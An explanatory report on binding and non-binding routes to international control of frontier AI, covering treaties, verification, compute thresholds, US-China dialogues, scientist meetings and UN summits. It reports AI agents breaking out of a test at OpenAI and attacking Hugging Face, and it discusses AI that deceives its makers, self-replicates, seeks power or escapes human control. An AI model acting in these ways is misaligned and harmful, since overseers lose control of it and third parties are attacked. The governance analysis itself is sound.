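# Binding international control of advanced AI and the non-binding alternatives: what is feasible

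## What makes an international agreement a control regime

International control of advanced AI means an arrangement in which states accept a limit on building or using the most capable AI systems and let others check that they comply. As of early December 2026, no such arrangement exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but diplomacy about AI is more than a decade old. In an interview with the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced the first UN debates to 2013, when a human rights investigator raised the problem of weapons that choose their own targets. UNESCO's ethical framework, principles from the OECD, a series of summit declarations and a UN scientific panel came later. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, describes these efforts as "vocabulary without obligation".

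Going further became an urgent question in 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the public learned in July that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The article adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported more incidents. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow worldwide. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats such warnings as grounds for urgent work on international rules.

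### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty, or binding agreement, is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. It can have any title, such as convention, protocol, accord or exchange of letters. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980, sets out the general rules for treaties. Its preamble describes free consent, good faith and *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept") as universally recognized.

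A treaty binds only states that consent to it. In most cases, a state is bound once it has ratified the treaty, formally declaring its consent after any approval its constitution requires, and enough other states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. Negotiating the text does not bind a state, and signing it usually does not either. States that do not join have no obligations under the treaty unless they agree to them; the Vienna Convention has a separate section on these "third states". This is a serious gap for AI, because a country that never joins may train any system it likes without violating the treaty.

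Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform, with a narrow exception for consent that a government gave in violation of its own rules on making treaties. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, yet its treaties still bind it because the duty to keep agreements is customary law older than the Convention. That duty could not originate in a treaty, since the treaty would need the same duty to be binding.

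Treaties normally bind states, but companies build nearly all frontier AI. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, describes two ways for a treaty to reach them: the parties undertake to pass domestic laws that bind their companies, or, less commonly, the treaty puts duties on the companies directly. He expects states to do most of the enforcement either way. If a government ratified a limit on AI training but failed to get the necessary law through its parliament, it would be in breach, and under Article 27 it could not use the parliament's failure to pass the law as an excuse.

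A political commitment is a promise that governments intend to keep but that does not legally bind them. A government that breaks one may lose trust and face retaliation, but the other side has no legal claim against it. For example, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major military operations. The first version would presumably cover a single drone's choice of target, while the second might not. Without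 a written text, there is no wording to settle which version the two leaders meant.

Company promises are another separate category. The Indian Express reports that technology firms signed a voluntary accord on internal monitoring and outside audits at the White House in late September, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is between firms and their own government, and no other state has a stake in whether the firms keep it.

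### Tracks one, 1.5 and two

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between officials, who alone can commit their governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a track one dialogue on AI. Track two talks are between private experts, such as academics and retired officials. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, well before the governments had a regular AI dialogue. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity so that nobody can hold their ministries to what they say.

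### The four parts of a control regime

A control regime sets a limit on an activity, specifies who is bound by it, checks whether they comply and provides a response if they do not. An arrangement that lacks one of these may still be useful, but it is not control in the sense that matters to a state deciding whether to limit its own activity.

Baker distinguishes between limits on the uses of AI, on its development, and on the industrial inputs it depends on. Banning a harmful use, as the European Union's AI Act does with social scoring, is simple to write but mainly addresses deliberate misuse. It doesn't cover a system that escapes its operators' control while doing a permitted job. Rules on development address that danger more directly. They might require developers to secure their models against theft, test them before release, or notify other states before a large training run and even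 wait for their approval. Small systems pose little risk, so such rules need a threshold, which somebody has to keep revising as the technology changes.

A control regime has to include the states that could exceed its limits. A ban signed only by countries that can't build frontier AI would be easy to negotiate but wouldn't restrain anyone. Baker sees a case for starting with a few leading states because it is faster, but says this would be less legitimate because harm from AI would not stay inside their borders.

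Verification is how parties find out whether the others comply. It can range from satellite pictures to on-site inspections. In the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the German lawyer Silja Vöneky points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties reserved the continent for peaceful research and accept unannounced inspections of their stations. The treaty is an encouraging legal precedent but a weaker technical one, because an Antarctic research station holds few valuable secrets, while an AI data center may hold a country's most valuable ones.

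In discussing how a regime responds to violations, Vöneky separates penalties for breaking a rule from liability for damage. A penalty can follow a forbidden training run that hurt no one, but liability applies only after harm occurs, so it offers little reassurance if the feared harm is too large to compensate. Baker mentions a third tool, denying AI chips to violators.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a good test case for these four parts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses the term "Super Intelligence". This is a difference in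 vocabulary, since the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general. Most writers on AI risk use it for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, which is also what it means in a treaty "against superintelligence".

Neither passage mentions a treaty or ratification, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover methods of testing models and a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel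 has parties but no limit, verification or response. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, for example, nothing public settles whether Washington would have to call, or what Beijing could ask for if it did.

A hotline may still be worth having. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the Seoul law professor Lee (2026) suggests that emergency mechanisms may be the minimum common ground available while a wider agreement takes years. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more concerned that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize the next step, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". It accepts that distrust and rivalry remain the deeper obstacles. A ratified treaty would face the same shortage of capable agencies, so making the hotline legally binding would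 not by itself fix that shortage.

### Legal force without control, and control without legal force

Whether an agreement is binding is a poor guide to whether it is effective, though people often treat the two as near synonyms. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has produced a convention on AI that is a full treaty but does not limit how capable an AI system may be. During the Cold War, by contrast, Western states ran an embargo against the Eastern Bloc through COCOM, which was not based on a treaty. COCOM had lists of forbidden goods, its members reviewed one another's exceptions, and each member state had export laws to punish smugglers. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no treaty either. In both cases, legal force came from national law.

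One state can impose controls on another without its agreement, as the United States does by restricting the AI chips that China may buy. But under a treaty, each side accepts a limit in exchange for the other's acceptance, which is presumably why a state would let inspectors in.

Five kinds of text that come up in AI diplomacy compare as follows.

| Text | Who speaks | Does it bind? | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
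|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statement | Private experts | No | Nothing, though it may propose limits | Nobody | Nothing |
| UN General Assembly resolution | UN member states | No, apart from the UN's internal business, such as its budget | Nothing by legal duty; it recommends conduct | Usually nobody, though the Assembly can ask for reports | Criticism at most |
| US-China AI incident channel | Two governments | Apparently not; the public wording contains no legal duty | Nothing; it provides for warnings | Nobody | Nothing public |
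| Council of Europe AI convention | States | Yes, for states that ratify, once it is in force | AI activities that conflict with human rights, democracy or the rule of law; no cap on capability or compute | National oversight bodies, and a conference to which the parties report | Consultation and negotiation; no fixed penalty |
| Draft treaty against superintelligence | Private authors, until governments take it up | Not as a draft; yes for states that ratify | The development of superintelligence, typically through a cap on training | Inspectors or a new agency, depending on the draft | Sanctions or stronger measures, depending on the draft |

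Of the last two rows, one is law that imposes light obligations, and the other has every part of a control regime on paper but no state supporting it. Advocates of a ban think the gap between them must close quickly. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that prohibition is the only option left because no known technique would keep humans in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. Vöneky observes that high-risk AI is unusual among dangerous technologies in having no international treaty of its own. She says that lawyers could turn an agreed red line into fairly watertight rules, and that the missing ingredient is political will. She is probably right about the drafting, but whether one state could detect another's violation is an engineering question that drafting can't settle.

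### Training compute and why chips are the usual object of control

An AI model of the current kind is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. Training means running data through the model in small pieces called tokens and adjusting the parameters again and again so that the model's predictions improve. Each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a common type of model a rule of thumb gives the total:

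training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

About two of the six operations are used to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 475 years to do this, while ten thousand of them would need about 17 days.

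Hardware attracts interest because it is much easier to police than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to training, which people can copy. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which rules or a ban apply, and anyone who wants to pass a high one in reasonable time needs a great many specialized chips, with the buildings and electricity to run them. Baker argues that states could control these chips because inspectors can count, find and track them, and governments can deny them to a buyer. A small number of firms dominate chip production, and ownership is also concentrated. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the US share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. If these figures are roughly right, an agreement between the United States and China would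 cover about nine tenths of the world's capacity.

Each of the three properties has a weakness. Counting chips measures what a country could train but reveals little about what it is training. Location can mislead because a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. The Straits Times reports that the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers for that reason. Denial works only while the buyer has no other source of chips. Bessent said the same week that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under license, because it is trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was many years behind.

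A trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Training it may take ten thousand chips, but running a copy takes far fewer, and a limit on training does not control copies that have leaked or that the developer has published. Baker concludes that controls on chips would need to be combined with restrictions on the spread of AI systems and chip-making technology. He bases these restrictions on the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the nuclear powers to hand over weapons or help other states make them.

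## Using scientist meetings and unofficial dialogues

Only governments can agree to control chips, and American and Chinese officials have rarely discussed AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024, then went more than two years without another. Scientists, former officials and think-tank staff kept meeting during that time.

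People at such meetings have no concessions to trade, but they can speak more freely because nothing they say counts as an offer. A serving official who asks whether the other side would accept inspectors reveals something about her own government's position, whereas a professor can ask with little risk of doing so. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the think tank's long dialogue with Tsinghua University explored new issues before either government had fully worked out its position.

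It is hard to tell whether a meeting has worked, meaning that it led a government to act differently or sooner than it otherwise would have. A joint statement shows only that the participants agreed with one another. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the meeting, so an evaluator has to rely on indirect evidence such as dates, names and wording.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

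The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior AI scientists from China and the West at five meetings. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), started the series with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu.

The first meeting was at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research center, lists 19 signatories. They asked governments to register models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centers, and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also called for red lines that would trigger the shutdown of a system and all its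 copies, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, drew up the red lines. By then the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

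- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Under the scientists' proposal, countries would register large training runs, and their rules would have to pass an international audit for them to have access to global markets. The proposal has a limit, a check and a penalty, which are most of the parts of a control regime. On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

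According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organizers meant the third meeting, in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, to work out how to enforce those lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body where national AI safety authorities would coordinate. The signatories included the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. New funds would pay for research into how states could check one another's claims. The language is softer than in Beijing, however, since the statement says that the international community "should consider" these steps.

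The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, was about AI that deceives its makers. Hinton, Yao, Bengio and Fu signed the statement, as did a researcher from Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese startup Stepfun. They asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of this repeats earlier statements, but that the signatories now said some of the danger was present in existing systems.

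The fifth meeting was at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders among the signatories. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It calls for thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, set down in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It also calls for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. Loss of control over AI appears only near the end. The focus on misuse was probably sensible, since neither Washington nor Beijing benefits from terrorists having more dangerous viruses, while both would give something up by accepting a limit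 on training.

The London text also shows how little force the Beijing red lines had. In 2024 the scientists wrote that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later they reported that some frontier systems could carry out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks, and that AI outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. Developers had arguably crossed two of the five lines, or come very close, and nothing happened because nobody had the authority to respond.

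### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government hosted a meeting about research rather than rules on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight wrote a consultation draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), circulated it to all the participants and revised it over several rounds. The document divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It leaves out policy research, and the contributors spoke only for themselves.

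The most useful idea in it for a negotiator is "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share without losing much. Boeing and Airbus, similarly, compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. For AI, candidates include risk thresholds, evaluations and some verification methods. The idea has limits, because a method for testing whether a model can attack a power grid may also reveal something about how to attack one.

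A second meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth research area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because prevention efforts had left gaps. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The main report is, in its own words, "not a policy document", but it sorts the research priorities by policy area. One priority is hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping commitments without exposing secrets.

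At least eight of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, including all four IDAIS founders, so agreement between the two series is weak evidence of a wider consensus. The 2025 list of contributors includes staff from public bodies in Singapore, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, but nobody from a US federal agency or a Chinese ministry.

### Unofficial channels between the United States and China

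The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI in national security had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that two private foundations paid for the talks and that the teams met quietly in neutral countries, through a pandemic and a change of US president. Brookings says the talks survived because both governments worry that AI could start or escalate a conflict neither wants, and that mutual trust had little to do with it.

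The results are modest and concrete. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreement on the importance of keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. The glossaries matter because a hotline is of little use if the two sides have different ideas of what an "incident" is.

Other channels cover AI along with trade. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of a track two dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. Former officials and experts discussed chips, AI and mobile networks off the record and wrote recommendations for their governments. A track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that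 Chinese government agencies took part, but names only one American participant, the Asia Society, which is a private body. If no US officials came, the meeting was track 1.5 only on the Chinese side.

### How ideas reach governments, and the Pugwash precedent

Political scientists call the people at such meetings an *epistemic community*. The standard definition, from Peter Haas in 1992, is a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Leaders turn to these experts when they face a problem they don't understand, and how the experts describe the problem shapes the options the leaders consider.

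This suggests how meetings between experts from rival countries could shape policy. The participants first agree on technical terms, so that "training run" or "loss of control" means the same thing in both countries. Those with access to officials at home then explain the idea to them privately, so that officials hear it as domestic advice and not as a foreign demand. Officials may not act on it for years. When a crisis or a summit makes them want an agreement quickly, they are likely to use a draft that already exists.

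The Pugwash conferences are the classic test of this theory. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. At the time, talks on a nuclear test ban were running into difficulty because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which the Soviet government saw as a cover for spying. American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for inspectors.

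By December, within months of the scientists suggesting the idea, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered to accept three such stations. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to have in addition to the stations. The treaty they signed in August 1963 did not include the stations. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

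Agreement on missile defense took longer. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the thinking behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. American strategists and scientists had argued that such defenses were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's, and a side that felt protected might strike first. Some of them took this argument into the US government, and the group also put it to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and similar meetings. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when he met President Lyndon Johnson in June 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that reflected it, and Adler gives the American experts much of the credit.

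Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) compares Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces under several leaders to explain why scientists' contacts mattered at some times and not at others. Evangelista attributes this to the structure of the political system. Few people could reach the top of the centralized Soviet state, but an idea that got there could quickly become policy. In the United States it was easy to get a hearing, but so many other groups could block a proposal that lasting results were hard to achieve. When Mikhail Gorbachev opened up Soviet politics in the late 1980s, both reformers and their opponents found more people willing to listen.

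Both books show that scientists' ideas reached people in power, but their evidence that the ideas changed the outcome is weaker. A leader who already wants restraint will invite scientists who recommend it, so their access may simply reflect his intentions. Timing could also explain the outcome, since Khrushchev made his offer two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders had strong reasons to want an agreement. Missile defenses were expensive and worked badly, which might have led to the 1972 treaty without Pugwash. Researchers also tend to study the meetings that preceded a treaty, because those that led nowhere left less to study.

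The IDAIS scientists wrote in Beijing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The history supports the more modest claim that scientists supplied ideas which governments used once they wanted a deal. Evangelista's argument about access seems relevant to China today, where one concerned adviser with access to the leadership may matter more than a long list of signatures. Concordia AI reports that the engineer Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo (the Communist Party's top leadership) on AI in April 2025, publicly warned three months later that self-improving AI could escape human control.

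### How dialogues fail

Some participants have no government officials to report to. IDAIS's accounts of its first four meetings mention senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, but they name no serving US official. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the US administration's preference for AI's opportunities over safety concerns as an obstacle to cooperation. Access to officials in China also has limits. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that Beijing supports its new AI safety association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, while its leaders' immediate priority is economic growth. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met a Politburo member and a vice minister, but the official summaries do not reveal which risks they discussed.

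A consensus statement can also hide disagreement. People who object strongly can decline to sign, and the final text does not record what the drafters took out. Vague wording can hide disagreement too. The Beijing red line on power-seeking, for example, forbids an AI to increase its power "unduly", and two governments could sign that while disagreeing about which real cases it covers.

The English and Chinese versions of the IDAIS statements differ. The English version of the Ditchley statement says AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version says it will. The London statement puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The English text recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", and only the Chinese adds that they should do so jointly.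 Most of these differences are probably translation slips, which are harmless in a scientists' statement. In a treaty, however, states would have to negotiate whether they must act jointly.

Many Western readers discount what Chinese participants say because the participants cannot openly contradict their government. This is a fair worry about foreign-policy experts at state universities and institutes. Concordia AI cautions that Chinese experts' comments around the May 2026 summit were not official policy, though it thinks they help shape the debate in China. Scientists seem to have more room to speak. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. That same month, Chinese scientists at Ditchley signed a far more specific call for mandatory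 registration, outside audits and forced shutdowns. Government control can also help scientists' ideas reach officials. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash, and the officials who granted it were also an audience for what the scientists brought home.

The most serious objection is that talking can replace acting. A government can point to a dialogue as evidence that it takes a danger seriously, and the participants and their funders have their own reasons to keep the meetings going. The IDAIS scientists asked for registration of models at each of their first three meetings, which suggests that governments were not listening closely. Still, it is hard to find a measure that Washington or Beijing put off because scientists were meeting. A more likely drawback is that the meetings take up the attention of a small number of qualified people.

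### Signs that a dialogue has worked

The easiest way to look for a dialogue's influence is to check whether its wording reappears in an official text. A match is stronger evidence if the phrase is unusual, if the dialogue used it first and if a participant helped draft the official text. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Brookings-Tsinghua group had recommended. But the United States had already made human control its policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. If the dialogue had an effect, it probably made China more willing to say the same, and proving that would take evidence from inside the Chinese government.

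China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is weaker evidence that scientist meetings influence policy. Concordia AI's summary includes emergency response and mutual recognition of safety tests, which resemble proposals scientists made in Venice ten months earlier. But these ideas are fairly generic, and the summary doesn't mention the scientists' more demanding proposals, red lines and registration. The plan was also issued in the name of a conference, not directly by the central government.

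Adoption by an organization that builds AI would be another sign that the dialogues have influence. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and a companion study checked 18 models against it. The categories overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. Western companies were already publishing similar frameworks, so IDAIS may have been only one of several influences. The framework is still better evidence than an official's reported enthusiasm, because people spent time and money developing it and testing models against it.

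A negotiator could also watch for participants joining official delegations, a ministry giving an office and a budget to something proposed in a dialogue, or officials asking the group to work on a particular problem. The strongest sign would be a government accepting a requirement it had previously refused, such as an outside audit of its leading developer, on terms drafted in a dialogue. No AI dialogue has led to that so far.

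## Using summits, UN resolutions and leaders' understandings

Since 2023, governments have made many promises about frontier AI, nearly all of them political commitments. They have kept some and quietly dropped others, and they worded many so vaguely that nobody could tell whether they had been kept.

### The AI summits

Britain announced the first AI summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but committed only to further cooperation.

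The summit had two practical results. The participants commissioned a scientific report on AI risk from a team under Yoshua Bengio, which delivered an interim version six months later and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that state bodies would test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the developers had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models. But by the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

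Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series at Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, where sixteen developers, later joined by four more, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, before the next summit, a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluation organization METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, about three fifths of the signatories. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

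Governments did worse with their own Seoul pledge. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit. They produced none, and no government had to explain why. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the pledge.

A company that breaks such a promise also faces few consequences. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety information weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them, and no arbiter existed to settle the dispute.

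France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 and broadened the agenda to include jobs, investment and energy. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and had too little on national security.

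At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom. It was easy to endorse because it consists of voluntary initiatives on matters such as access to AI and skills. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently did not consider the declaration a form of it. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

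Membership of the AI summits has roughly tripled since Bletchley, and the discussion has drifted away from dangerous capabilities. This is partly because a larger group is harder to keep focused, but also because most of the newcomers have no frontier developer to restrain and mainly want to know whether they will get to use the technology.

### General Assembly resolutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

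In 2024 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, which was adopted in March with more than 120 co-sponsors. China's resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, followed in July with more than 140. The two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions. The American resolution comes closest to a prohibition when it calls on states to stop using AI systems they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but each state judges whether its own systems comply.

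Both resolutions leave out military AI, on which states find it harder to agree. In late 2025 more than 110 states voted for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The Assembly can pass such a resolution over the objections of the countries it is meant for, but those countries can ignore it.

The General Assembly has more power over the UN's own institutions than over member states. In September 2024 member states agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding goals for digital technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI and holding a regular intergovernmental dialogue. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the Compact, told Goldberg that language on AI safety met a fair amount of resistance. Some developing countries suspected that "safety" would be used to deny them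 the technology, much as nuclear non-proliferation had been. She thinks the growing agreement that safety needs to be discussed at all is very recent.

The Assembly settled the details in a resolution of 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Each year the panel summarizes existing research in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties. Its first session is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, so participants don't have to negotiate a text. Neither body deals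 with military uses of AI.

Consensus on the panel broke down in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but the US vote could not stop it from starting work.

The panel was outspoken within months. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that it warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the July attack on Hugging Face. The panel can probably work faster because its members can publish without government approval. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes the conclusions awkward to disown later. They are freer to ignore what the AI panel publishes. On 22 September, Aguirre also reports, Trump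 told the Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

### Bridgetown and the Paris Call

Trump's position was atypical that week in New York. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. Two months later, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates came from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026).

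News agencies reported two versions of a request that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made there. dpa-AFX quotes him as calling for member states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, quotes him as asking them to draw up the framework over the next year, with independent and credible oversight. He may well have said both, but the requests are very different. The UN took almost 17 months just to go from promising a scientific panel to having a list of its members, so a finished framework within a year looks optimistic. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December and can only recommend the subject to his successor.

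The framework would not be a treaty. Mediafax reports that the summit aimed to find common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents among them. A binding limit would need these too. For example, if two countries test the same model for its ability to attack computer networks and get different results, they cannot enforce a limit on that ability.

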